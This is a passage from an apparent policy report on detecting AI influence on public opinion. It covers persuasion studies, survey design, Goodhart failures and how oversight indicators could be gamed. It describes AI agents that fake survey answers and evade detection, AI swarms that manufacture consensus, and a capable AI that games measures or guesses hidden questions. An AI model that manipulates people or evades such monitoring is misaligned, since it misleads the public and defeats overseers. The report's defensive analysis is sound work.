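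The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. The average effect was 8.3 points when a model was simply told to be persuasive and 10.6 when it was told to rely on facts and evidence. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. Automated fact-checking rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. But for the most persuasive version of GPT-4o, only 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to fabricate information, it made more inaccurate claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive.

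Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to move. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), voters in the United States, Canada and Poland were randomly assigned to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that more than 2,300 Americans took part and that support moved by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Most of the AI's claims were accurate, but in all three countries it made more inaccurate claims when it argued for right-leaning candidates. The shift was larger among voters who opposed the AI's candidate. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that an AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards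 her in about six minutes.

A shift of a few points on such a scale may not change any votes. In the peer review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee noted that someone who goes from 100 to 98 hasn't conceded much, and asked how many people had switched sides. Another pointed out that the researchers hadn't measured behaviour such as turnout or donations.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured donations and compared AI with skilled people. Its four experiments included 6,923 people, who chatted by text without being told whether their partner was human. The skilled people included debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and canvassers who worked for a British fundraising firm.

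| Persuader | Shift towards the assigned position, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen people | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI limited to the debaters' speed and message length | About 10 points |
| AI without limits | About 13 points |

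The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when it had to write as slowly and briefly as they did. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37. In the donation experiment, people could give away part of a £1 bonus. Compared with people who had a neutral chat, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

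Most of the influence faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months.

These results probably overstate the effect of one ordinary conversation. The researchers paid the participants and instructed the AI to persuade them, and nobody argued the other side. Outside an experiment, few people will debate a single policy with a chatbot for 14 minutes, the median length in the 2026 experiments on opinions. If a tenth of the population had one such conversation, the national average would move by about 1.3 points at first and about 0.2 points ten months later. But many people talk to chatbots every week,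 and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

### Suggestions that finish people's sentences

An AI can also influence people who haven't asked for its opinion. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side as they wrote. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely as people without an assistant to write a paragraph that agreed with it. Their answers to a later survey also shifted towards its view.

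*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) found a similar shift in two experiments with 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published the work in March 2026. The topics included the death penalty, standardized testing and voting rights for felons. Most participants didn't notice that the suggestions were biased. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a 1-to-5 scale, even among people who didn't accept the suggested text. That is an eighth of the scale, about as large as the immediate effect of a persuasive conversation, though participants took the survey right after the writing task. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions shifted attitudes more than ready-made arguments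 did.

An investigator therefore can't find this kind of influence by asking people whether an AI changed their minds, and reading what they write isn't enough. AI help also distorts how readers perceive writers and their opinions, as *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) describes, so researchers need to survey the writers privately, without the assistant. Researchers also know little about how the influence develops during writing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) points out that earlier experiments showed that an assistant's opinions end up in the text, but didn't show in detail how its suggestions introduce new ideas.

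### What a survey could detect

Imagine that half a country uses an AI that moves its users' opinions by 2 points on a 100-point scale, and that nobody else's opinions change. The national average then moves by 1 point. To detect a difference of δ points between two independent groups, an agency has to survey

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

people in each group. Here σ is the standard deviation of individual answers. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives the agency an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, which statisticians call 80% power.

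If σ is 30 and δ is 1, n is about 14,000, so the agency would need to survey about 14,000 people before the AI's release and another 14,000 afterwards. Comparing users with non-users takes only about 3,500 people per group, because the difference between them is the full 2 points, and doubling the difference cuts the required sample to a quarter. If the agency instead questioned the same people before and after the release, and their two answers correlated at 0.8, a panel of about 2,800 could detect the 1-point national change.

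But users talk to non-users, post online and vote on the same committees. If non-users move by 1 point as a result, the national average moves by 1.5 points instead of 1, while the gap between the groups shrinks from 2 points to 1. The agency would then need about 14,000 people in each group to detect the gap, and its estimate would be only half of the AI's real effect on users. The more an AI's influence spreads to non-users, the more the comparison understates it, and if everyone moved equally, the comparison would show no effect at all.

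AI users also differ from non-users to begin with. They may be younger, for example, and so may have been changing their minds for other reasons. A larger sample would measure that difference more precisely but would not remove it.

### Linking the shift to a model

Researchers have several ways to separate an AI's effect from everything else, but nearly all of them depend on the developer.

| Design | What researchers compare | What the developer has to provide | Main weakness |
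|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized holdout | Users who get a new version and randomly chosen users who keep the old one | Random assignment and a way to survey both groups | Users influence one another and may use other AIs |
| Staggered release | Regions that get a version early and regions that get it late | A schedule drawn by lot, with gaps of months | Regions can drift apart for other reasons |
| Before-and-after break | Opinion shortly before and after a release | Dates of all changes, including unannounced ones | Other events may happen at the same time |
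| Slant audit | The model's answers to matched questions from opposite sides | Access to the exact versions the public uses, including old ones | It measures the model's slant, not its effect on people |

A randomized holdout gives the strongest evidence, because chance alone decides who gets the new version. The developer has an interest in finding no effect, so it shouldn't run the holdout alone. An outside body could assign the versions at random, survey consenting users and keep the results. But a holdout only measures the difference between two versions. If both influence users equally in the same direction, the holdout will show no effect. To measure the total effect, researchers would have to pay randomly chosen people to give up AI for a while, and those who agreed might not be typical.

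Assigning whole towns instead of individuals reduces spillovers, because most of a user's neighbours then have the same version. However, people in one town tend to resemble each other, so each additional answer from that town contributes less information. If researchers survey 100 users per town and answers within a town have a correlation of 0.02, they need about three times as many people:

1 + (100 − 1) × 0.02 ≈ 3.

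Each group grows from 3,500 users to about 10,500, spread over 105 towns. A developer could do this with a new version of a chatbot, but few governments could arrange it without the developer's help.

In a staggered release, researchers compare the change in opinion in regions that get the new version early with the change in regions still waiting. If support for a policy rises by 3 points in the early regions and 1 point in the others, the estimated effect is 2 points. The late regions provide a second test, because support there should rise by the same extra 2 points once they get the new version. The gap between releases must be long enough to survey people before the late regions get it, which rules out a two-day rollout like that of the sycophantic GPT-4o.

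Before-and-after comparisons are the easiest to arrange, but they are also the easiest to misread. For instance, the analysis of WildChat conversations around changes of model found drops in diversity but couldn't show which difference between versions had caused them. Researchers can strengthen the design by checking whether opinion also shifted among users of a rival AI at the same time. They can also include a question that the new version answers the same way as the old one. If opinion jumped on that question too, something other than the new version was probably responsible.

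A slant audit is most useful when combined with one of the other designs. Suppose auditors find that a new version leans left on five issues and right on five others, and they publish the list before anyone surveys its users. If users then move in the predicted direction on all ten, a recession or a popular politician is an unlikely explanation, because it would have to produce the same mixed pattern. If the issues moved independently, the probability of getting all ten right by luck would be about one in 1,000. They don't, so the real probability is higher, but the match would still be much better evidence than a shift on one issue.

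Outsiders can do some of this without permission. Piccardi's team altered people's feeds on X with a browser extension, and researchers could try something similar with a chatbot's website. This method wouldn't work on phone apps, and it can't recover a version the developer has already withdrawn. At a minimum, developers should keep old versions and a dated record of changes, because nobody can reconstruct these later.

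### When the AI may simply be right

Even a perfect holdout would show only that the AI changed people's minds. An honest, well-informed AI would do that too, by correcting mistakes. People would trust it more as they found it reliable, and they would agree more often about the facts. A manipulative AI could produce the same rise in trust and agreement.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) treats the two questions separately. It defines an AI as influencing someone if the person's preferences, beliefs or emotions develop differently from how they would have if the AI had done nothing. A holdout is meant to estimate that difference. The definition covers a good teacher as well as a con artist, so the agency still needs a test of whether the influence was legitimate.

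Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, describes an ideal in which voters consider the evidence for many views and the better argument wins. This ideal requires reliable information, so auditors should check whether the AI's claims were true, which they can do on a large scale. But accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as David Rand, a senior researcher on both the *Science* and *Nature* papers, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). For example, an AI could give a parent ten true reasons to close the village school and leave out the two-hour bus journey. To find omissions, auditors could compare the AI's claims with a list that supporters and opponents had drawn up together, although the two sides may not agree on what belongs there.

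People can't be relied on to apply the truth test themselves. In the 2026 experiments, whether listeners thought a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion.

Another proposed test is disclosure, or telling people that they are dealing with an AI and what it is trying to do. This respects their right to know but may not protect them. Nature Asia notes that the AI in Lin's experiments persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to. Williams-Ceci's team warned some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, and neither prevented the shift. Developers also can't disclose a slant they haven't noticed. Disclosure can also make people reject good advice. In *Perceived political bias in large language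 models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics by arguing for the consensus among academic economists. It was less persuasive when people had been led to see it as politically biased, though the case for the consensus was no weaker.

### Asking people whether they approve

Influence may be legitimate if the people it changed endorse it after they have had time to reflect, since they are perhaps the best judges. But the influence may also have changed the standards they use to judge it.

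Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical user, Bob, whose AI can turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob doesn't want this, and he initially values each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but once he believes them he values each further exposure at +100. An AI that tries to satisfy whatever preferences Bob has at each moment loses 100 in the first round and gains 100 in every later one, so converting him yields a net gain of 100 over three rounds. Afterwards Bob sincerely approves of the change, though it would have horrified him beforehand.

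Trusting the earlier self instead doesn't solve the problem. If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, an AI that serves his original preferences will keep him one. The paper adapts another case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, about a man who longs to be a poet but will hate the life once he has it. An AI that kept serving his first ambition would leave him permanently unhappy.

Carroll et al. compare eight views on whose preferences an AI should serve. An overseer judging an AI's influence faces much the same choice.

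| Whose preferences count | Where the standard fails |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | It rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | It ignores what they wanted before the AI changed them |
| The person's at the start | It can lock in views they would have outgrown |
| Those they would have developed without the AI | It rules out helping them develop further, and may still permit harmful influence |
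| The person's at each moment, with all influence forbidden | The AI may be unable to do anything useful |
| The person's now, with no regard for the future | It permits influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| One set that somebody has judged correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still push people away from it |
| Every set the person could come to hold | Often only doing nothing satisfies all of them |

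The last standard is Carroll's own proposal. An AI passes if each version of the person, judging by its own preferences, would be at least as well off with the AI as without it. Among the policies that pass, the AI should choose one that can't be improved for one version without making another worse off. This standard would allow an assistant to teach Bob to cook, if no version of him minded. It would rule out almost any influence on views about abortion or immigration, because the person before the influence and the person after it disagree about which view is better. An overseer could use the standard to clear harmless cases quickly, but not to settle political ones.

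Carroll and colleagues also mention that people may have preferences about how they change, which their model can't express directly. That suggests a more practical form of the endorsement test. Before people use an AI, researchers could ask which methods of persuasion they would accept, such as new evidence, personal stories, flattery or leaving out the other side's case. Auditors could then check transcripts for methods those people had rejected. People can agree to hear evidence without knowing what it will convince them of, but they may not foresee how a method will work on them.

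### Seeing whether people will change their minds again

Someone who holds a belief for good reasons should give it up if those reasons turn out to be wrong. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to discuss a policy with an AI or to read a balanced briefing. Suppose support rises from 50 to 62 in both groups. The researchers then show everyone strong new evidence against the main argument for the policy. If support falls to 54 among people who read the briefing but only to 60 among those who talked to the AI, the AI has made its users less willing to reconsider. Researchers would have missed this effect if they had only checked whether the AI's claims were true or asked its users whether they approved.

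However, the AI might have given its users several other good reasons for their belief, in which case they were right to change their minds less. To check this, researchers would have to ask people for their reasons before showing them the evidence. A good teacher also prepares students for bad counterarguments, which can look from the outside like teaching them to ignore good ones. People who readily change their minds may seem open-minded but still depend completely on the AI, dropping a belief as soon as it tells them to. The new evidence should therefore come from a source unconnected to the AI.

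It also helps to know whether the AI's persuasiveness depends on being right. Hackenburg and colleagues cite separate experiments in which AI talked people out of conspiracy beliefs and into them, so the fact that an AI changed someone's mind is weak evidence that the new belief is true. Auditors could adapt the method that Jones's team used to study trust, and have copies of the same model argue for the right and the wrong answer to questions that experts have settled. If the model moves people 12 points towards the truth and 10 points towards falsehood, its influence barely depends on whether it is right. If the figures are 12 and 2, its users are judging the arguments fairly well. This test measures how well people resist a misleading AI. To learn whether the deployed model misleads them, auditors would still have to check which side it takes when nobody tells it what to argue.

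All of this works less well for questions of value, such as whether a country should admit more refugees even if that leaves its existing citizens somewhat worse off, because there are no established answers to check opinions against. An overseer can still check whether the AI presented both sides fairly and used only methods that people had agreed to. If it did and opinion still changed, the overseer has no good grounds for treating the change as harm.

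## How can the indicators be gamed or corrupted?

An overseer judging whether an AI has a harmful influence relies on surveys, transcripts and expert ratings, and some of the people affected by the judgment can distort all three. A developer might lose sales if these measures indicated harm, and its rivals might gain. The developer may also have trained the AI to do well on the same measures.

Goodhart's law, in its usual modern form, is that a measure tends to lose its value as evidence once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original point in 1975 about statistical regularities used for control. Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is that an indicator used to make decisions also tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". For example, if council funding depended on an index of argument quality,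 councillors might give speeches designed to score well and stop answering one another, which would make the index misleading and the debate worse.

### Four ways a measure can fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which pursuing a measure can break its link with the goal.

Regressional failure comes from choosing whatever scores highest on an imperfect measure. Suppose a developer tries out 20 versions of a chatbot and releases the one whose users argue best. The winner is probably good, but it was probably lucky too. If the true differences between versions have a standard deviation of 3 points and the trial's random error has one of 4, a version that scores 10 points above average has an expected true advantage of

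10 × 3² / (3² + 4²) = 3.6 points,

assuming that both follow a normal distribution. Manheim and Garrabrant note that no imperfect measure avoids this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests it is the easiest of the four to deal with, since an overseer who knows the size of the error can correct for it as above.

Extremal failure happens when a measure goes outside the range in which anyone tested it. If the effective number of views rises from two to six, people might well be hearing more rival arguments. But if an AI gave every user a private theory of school funding, the number could reach 500, and people would have too little in common to argue about. This failure is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and the quality of public reasoning can change abruptly. Setting an upper alarm level for diversity, as well as a lower one, would give some protection.

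In causal failure, the overseer's own intervention breaks the link between an indicator and what it is meant to measure. Suppose a ministry learns that people who acknowledge objections tend to reason well, so it has schools drill pupils in phrases for doing so. Scores for respecting counterarguments rise without anyone cheating, but using the phrases is no longer evidence that someone has understood the other side.

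Adversarial failure involves someone whose goals differ from the overseer's. One form is the cobra effect, named after a story, possibly untrue, that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. An AI rewarded for low polarization could similarly discourage people from voicing disagreement, perhaps by often remarking that politics upsets others. If the public is spread evenly over five equally spaced positions from 0 to 1, and half the people at the two ends stop answering surveys, the measured variance falls by a quarter, from 0.125 to about 0.094, although nobody has changed their mind. The overseer might detect this by tracking how many people decline to answer.

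In the other adversarial form, someone exploits their knowledge of how the overseer will use the measure. For example, a company could fill a rival's user forums with hostile posts, hoping that the overseer will blame the rival's AI and restrict it. So an overseer has to guard against deliberate false alarms as well as concealed harm.

Optimizing a measure too hard can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the effect depends on how often very large gaps between the measure and the goal occur. When such gaps are rare but not negligible, optimizing the measure can damage the goal. Public reasoning may well be like this, because a few strategies, such as frightening people into silence, would greatly improve a polarization score while doing serious damage.

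A more capable AI is more likely to find ways to game the indicators. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied models trained against an imperfect measure and cautioned that the models were too weak to manipulate it deliberately. Its results may therefore not hold for today's much more capable models.

### Fake answers in surveys

Surveys supply the data for most measures of polarization and trust. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood showed that an AI agent could complete online surveys while posing as a consistent human character and evade nearly all existing detection methods. His abstract, reprinted in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?* (2025), concludes that survey researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer comes from a human.

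According to Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026), a few dozen fake answers or fewer would have changed the predicted winner in each of seven major national polls before the 2024 American election. So few were needed because the race was close, but an oversight signal may also depend on small changes. If 50 fake respondents join a survey of 1,500 people whose average answer is 50 out of 100, and all of them answer 100, the average rises by about 1.6 points. That is most of the effect Piccardi's team got by changing people's feeds for a week.

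Other survey researchers think Westwood overstated the danger. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who get AI help with their answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate within a survey company's panel without human involvement. Westwood demonstrated the second kind, but corrupting a well-run panel on a large scale would take the third. Such an agent would need a credible account history and would have to pass the company's identity checks. Rothschild and colleagues also object that Westwood withheld his code, so nobody can check his central claims. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply. One of the researchers who wrote the reply works for Prolific, a survey company, and another used to advise it.

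Prolific also funded a study of how common AI respondents are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that was probably not written by a human. The figure was about 16% for Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, but those responses were so poor that they probably came from old-fashioned scripted bots. Westwood replied that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders examine its detection tool. The study also used participants with high approval ratings, who may be more reliable than average.

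*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) is more informative because it first checked its detection tests on 211 people who took the survey in person. Some tests were useless because many real people failed them. The researchers then applied the five best tests to seven online platforms.

| Source of respondents | Failed the best single test | Failed at least one of five |
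|---|---|---|
| In person | 0% | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 7.9% | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 9.5% | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 37.0% | 41.0% |

These percentages aren't exact counts of AI agents, since a person who pastes in text or looks up answers can fail too. But the suspect responses did change a result. On average, MTurk respondents rated using AI to complete surveys as more ethical than in-person respondents did (2.33 compared with 0.86). After the researchers removed the suspect responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

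An agent built with full knowledge of the detection tests escaped detection every time. Zhang and colleagues find this less worrying than it sounds, because each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1. That should deter people who take surveys for money, but not someone who wants to influence national policy. A government or a large company could easily afford the $6,230 needed to generate 1,000 fake responses. Getting 1,000 accounts past identity checks would probably be harder.

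Fraud that may have nothing to do with AI can also ruin a survey. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* describes a Californian health survey with 1.4 fraudulent records for every valid one. If the researchers had kept the fraudulent records, they would have overestimated families' access to specialists. The two best detection methods combined missed about a quarter of the fraud. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that some apparent bots were people abroad with limited English who wanted the payment.

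Real respondents can also distort the indicators by using chatbots. In a pilot described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. This suggests that many might have used AI, though it doesn't prove it. If respondents polish their answers with similar chatbots, a text-based measure of viewpoint diversity will fall even if their opinions are as varied as before.

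### Manufactured agreement online

Fake participants can also distort measures of what people write in public, which an agency might use instead of surveys. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns of groups of AI agents that keep the same identities over time, pursue a shared aim in different voices and adapt to people's responses with little human supervision. By posting in many communities at once, a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like common sense. People might then adopt it because they think most others have.

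Suppose 1,000 real people post about schooling, with 200 on each of five positions. If 1,000 fake accounts all back one position, its share rises from 20% to 60%, and the effective number of views drops from 5 to 3.4. To an overseer, diversity would appear to have fallen sharply, even though real people's views hadn't changed. Fake accounts could also hide a real loss of diversity. If all 1,000 people held the same position and 1,000 fake accounts spread evenly over four others, the effective number would rise from 1 to 4.

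A false reading can also become true. If fake accounts make a view look like the majority opinion and real people then move towards it, an accurate survey a year later will find that agreement. The overseer should therefore keep and investigate the suspect data, because it may be the earliest sign of the harm.

Schroeder and colleagues present most of these harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms work. Russia's 2016 influence operation on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and 1% of users saw 70% of its posts. But people ran that operation by hand, and AI could make similar efforts cheaper and more adaptable.

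Platforms can look for accounts that coordinate in statistically unlikely ways without deciding which opinions are true. But grassroots campaigns also coordinate and often grow suddenly, so an agency that deleted suspicious accounts before calculating its index might remove a real minority from the data. Publishing the index both with and without those accounts would be safer.

### Do pessimistic experts lower the scores?

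Expert ratings don't depend on anonymous respondents, but a shared change in the experts' mood can bias them. Little and Meng (2023), in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, found that expert-based indexes of democracy had declined worldwide in recent years, while more objective indicators, such as election results, had changed little. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic, or that leaders might have switched to subtler ways of undermining democracy. They couldn't rule out a major decline that only expert judgment can detect, but didn't think the evidence justified claiming one.

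The second explanation would be a case of Goodhart's law. If outside observers mainly count stolen elections, a leader who wants more power has good reason to weaken courts and broadcasters instead. Objective indicators are less affected by raters' mood than expert ratings are, but leaders can more easily avoid triggering them. *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues), written by V-Dem researchers, defends expert ratings and points out that observable indicators have errors and biases of their own.

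*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) uses observable facts to predict what the expert indexes should show. It finds a decline that starts later and is milder than in some of the original indexes. In their rejoinder, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng write that everyone in the dispute accepts that some countries are becoming less democratic.

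V-Dem researchers later tested the pessimism explanation on their own coders. *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 334 experts, 88% of whom thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. Experts who were gloomier about the world also tended to be gloomier about their own country. To test whether one view caused the other, the researchers asked a random half about the world first. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), that half rated the trend in their own country's democracy at 0.31 on average, compared with 0.35 for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

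When also asked about local restaurants, experts who had just thought about global democracy were significantly less positive about their quality, at 0.63 compared with 0.71. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts keep their mood out of judgments in their own field. They may be right, but the estimate for democracy is too uncertain to rule out an effect as large as the one for restaurants. A single question is also a weak way to change the mood of people who follow this news for a living.

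The experts' past ratings of their countries are more reassuring, since these were more closely related to their views of local trends than to their views of the world. However, the link with global pessimism was strongest for the eight ratings the researchers had judged most vulnerable because they were vague and complex. Questions about how respectfully leaders treat counterarguments are also hard to answer precisely. If alarm about chatbots became common, experts might lower their ratings of public debate in every country at once, so an overseer should be cautious about a worldwide drop that no other kind of data confirms.

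### When the judge shares the fault

AI could also bias the measurement, because agencies may use language models to score arguments, summarise public opinion or brief the experts who rate countries. If those models have the same faults as the AI under scrutiny, the measure can fail just when the overseer needs it. For example, Peter's team found that post-training made nuclear power less prominent in many models' answers about climate change. If a similar model summarised a public consultation, it might leave out nuclear power too, and the overseer couldn't tell whether citizens had stopped mentioning it.

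An AI judge may give higher scores to prose that resembles its own. Suppose it gives AI-drafted speeches half a point more than equally good speeches by people. If the share of AI-drafted speeches rises from 10% to 70%, the average score rises by 0.3 points even if the arguments are no better. An agency can test for this bias by giving the judge pairs of texts that make the same argument, one written by a person and one by an AI. It should use several AI writers, including one closely related to the judge, because the size of the bias might vary from one writer to another.

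Human raters aren't necessarily a neutral standard for this test. *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original* showed people in Britain answers from the BBC programme *Question Time* alongside AI imitations, without telling them that an AI had written some. People rated the imitations higher, even for authenticity. If they were responding mainly to fluency, a human panel would have much the same bias as the AI judge. Raters should therefore assess a plain, human-written summary of each argument as well as the original text.

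Adding more AI judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If n judges are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are worth about 1.5. Their close agreement would look like strong confirmation, but most of it would come from errors they share.

The same calculation applies to V-Dem's country experts if they start getting their information from the same chatbots. Outsiders could then influence the ratings without contacting an expert. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network of websites, known as Pravda, that seems designed to be collected as AI training data rather than read by people. A false story could pass from such a site into a model, then into an expert's briefing, and then into a country's score. V-Dem could ask experts which AI tools they used and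 check whether those who used the same tool give unusually similar ratings.

### What would protect the measurements?

In-person panels are the best protection against fake respondents. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that worries about AI respondents almost disappear in face-to-face interviews, which two long-running American surveys, the American National Election Studies and the General Social Survey, still use. An agency has to pay for interviewers, travel and repeated visits, so it would probably survey fewer people or survey them less often. Andrew Gordon, who led the Prolific study, also warns that in-person samples are typically less diverse than online ones. But even a panel of about 2,800 people, questioned twice, could reveal a one-point national shift under the assumptions used earlier.

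In-person interviews should be a good defence even against a very capable AI, because the interviewer can see that a person is answering. The AI may have persuaded that person beforehand, but the survey is meant to detect such persuasion. The results would still be vulnerable after the interview if an AI could alter the agency's files, so the agency should keep paper records and regularly compare a sample of them with the database.

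Keeping some measures secret makes them harder to game. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, independent experts who didn't know the tests built agents that failed every time, while the agent built with full knowledge of the tests always passed. The researchers therefore recommend varying the tests. But secrecy also prevents citizens from challenging a measure, and it could let an agency quietly drop a question whose answers embarrassed it. To guard against such changes, the agency could publish a digital fingerprint of the questions in advance, which reveals nothing about them but lets anyone confirm later that they are the same.

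Secret questions also conflict with the need to keep wording the same from year to year. An agency could ask a fixed public set every year and add a hidden set that it changes regularly. If scores on the public questions improved while scores on the hidden ones didn't, somebody might be gaming the public set. Secrecy would probably fail eventually against an AI more capable than its overseers. The AI could guess the hidden questions from published research and the agency's past questions, or get them from someone who used the AI to draft them.

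Several independent measures are harder to corrupt than one. If someone has a 20% chance of gaming each of three measures, and success on one doesn't affect the others, the chance of gaming all three is under 1%. If all three rely on the same AI judge, that chance could be as high as 20%. An agency therefore gains most by combining different kinds of evidence, such as interviews, court records and unscripted answers at public hearings. But each added measure costs money and produces more false positives. In the study of survey platforms, no in-person participant failed the best single test, but 2.4% failed at least one of the five tests.

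Using several measures makes the indicators harder to game, and people running a manipulation campaign might give up. A highly capable AI that benefited from good scores could search for ways to raise all of them together. It could do this by improving how people reason, but getting them to repeat well-rehearsed reasons in every setting might be easier. Using several measures is therefore a strong defence against outside manipulation, but a weaker one if developers train an AI on the indicators themselves. Developers should keep the indicators out of the AI's training rewards, and auditors should check that they have.

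The last defence is to have people who don't use the AI audit the results. They can read the original interviews and speeches without its summaries, and they are less likely to have adopted its assumptions. Their audits would be slower than automated analysis, and the agency would have to train and pay people willing to work without a tool their colleagues find useful. It would also be hard to confirm that they avoided the AI at home. People who already avoid the AI may be unusual, for example more hostile to technology, so it would be better to choose auditors at random from qualified volunteers and pay them to give it up for several years.

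Even these auditors would read news and talk to friends influenced by the AI, so they would become less independent as its use spread. They could still notice that a summary had left out nuclear power, or that citizens in different towns gave the same reason in the same words. But they would probably miss a subtle slant in arguments they couldn't follow themselves, and a more capable AI would make more of those arguments.

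## How would the indicators be combined and acted on?

A fall in viewpoint diversity or a rise in polarization can have harmless causes, so even an agency with sound data has to work out what the readings mean. Looking at several measures together may rule out some explanations, because learning and steering should affect each measure differently.

### Patterns across the five measures

The table shows the probable result for each measure in four cases. These predictions come from reasoning about how the measures work rather than from data, because nobody has recorded all five measures in a society known to fit one of the cases.

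| Measure | Shared learning | Homogenizing steering | Divisive steering | Ordinary political conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint diversity | Falls where new evidence has appeared | Falls even without new evidence | Falls within each camp | Often falls within each camp |
| Polarization | Falls or holds steady | Usually falls | Rises | Rises |
| Trust calibration | Improves | Worsens, or was already poor | Worsens | Often worsens for sources linked to the other side |
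| Quality of public argument | Holds steady or improves | Prepared texts improve, unaided answers don't | Respect for opponents falls | Respect falls, but justification may improve |
| Ability to change course | Holds steady | Slowly falls | Falls through deadlock | Falls through deadlock, may recover after an election |

Diversity falls both when people learn the same things and when AI steers them toward the same views, but the other measures can help distinguish these cases. People who have learned something should be able to explain it without an AI and should be better than before at rejecting wrong advice. These measures work much less well on questions of value, where nobody can score whether people trust the right advice, and people who were steered may still give fluent reasons. If a country's views on euthanasia converge over five years, the readings could be the same whether citizens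 debated the question well or took their answer from a chatbot.

Divisive steering by AI and ordinary political conflict are practically indistinguishable. Human campaigners also mislead voters and insult opponents, and a party may use AI in its campaign, so both can occur together. To tell them apart, the agency would need evidence that links the change to a particular system, such as a randomized holdout, rather than more indicators.

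Some steering would produce no pattern. For example, if everyone moved from one shared position to another, only the average position would reveal the change.

How much a second measure adds depends on where its data come from. Suppose an agency starts with a 20% probability that an AI is steering the public on some question and an 80% probability that people are learning. It then finds a fall in diversity that is twice as likely under steering as under learning, which raises the probability of steering to 33%. A fall in trust calibration that is four times as likely under steering raises it to 67%. But if both readings come from one online survey full of fake respondents, the second adds almost nothing.

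### What an average hides

Governments and journalists like a single number, so somebody will propose averaging the five measures into an index of public reasoning. Suppose each measure runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores better, and all five start at 80. If, five years later, four have risen to 95 and the ability to change course has collapsed to 20, the average is still 80.

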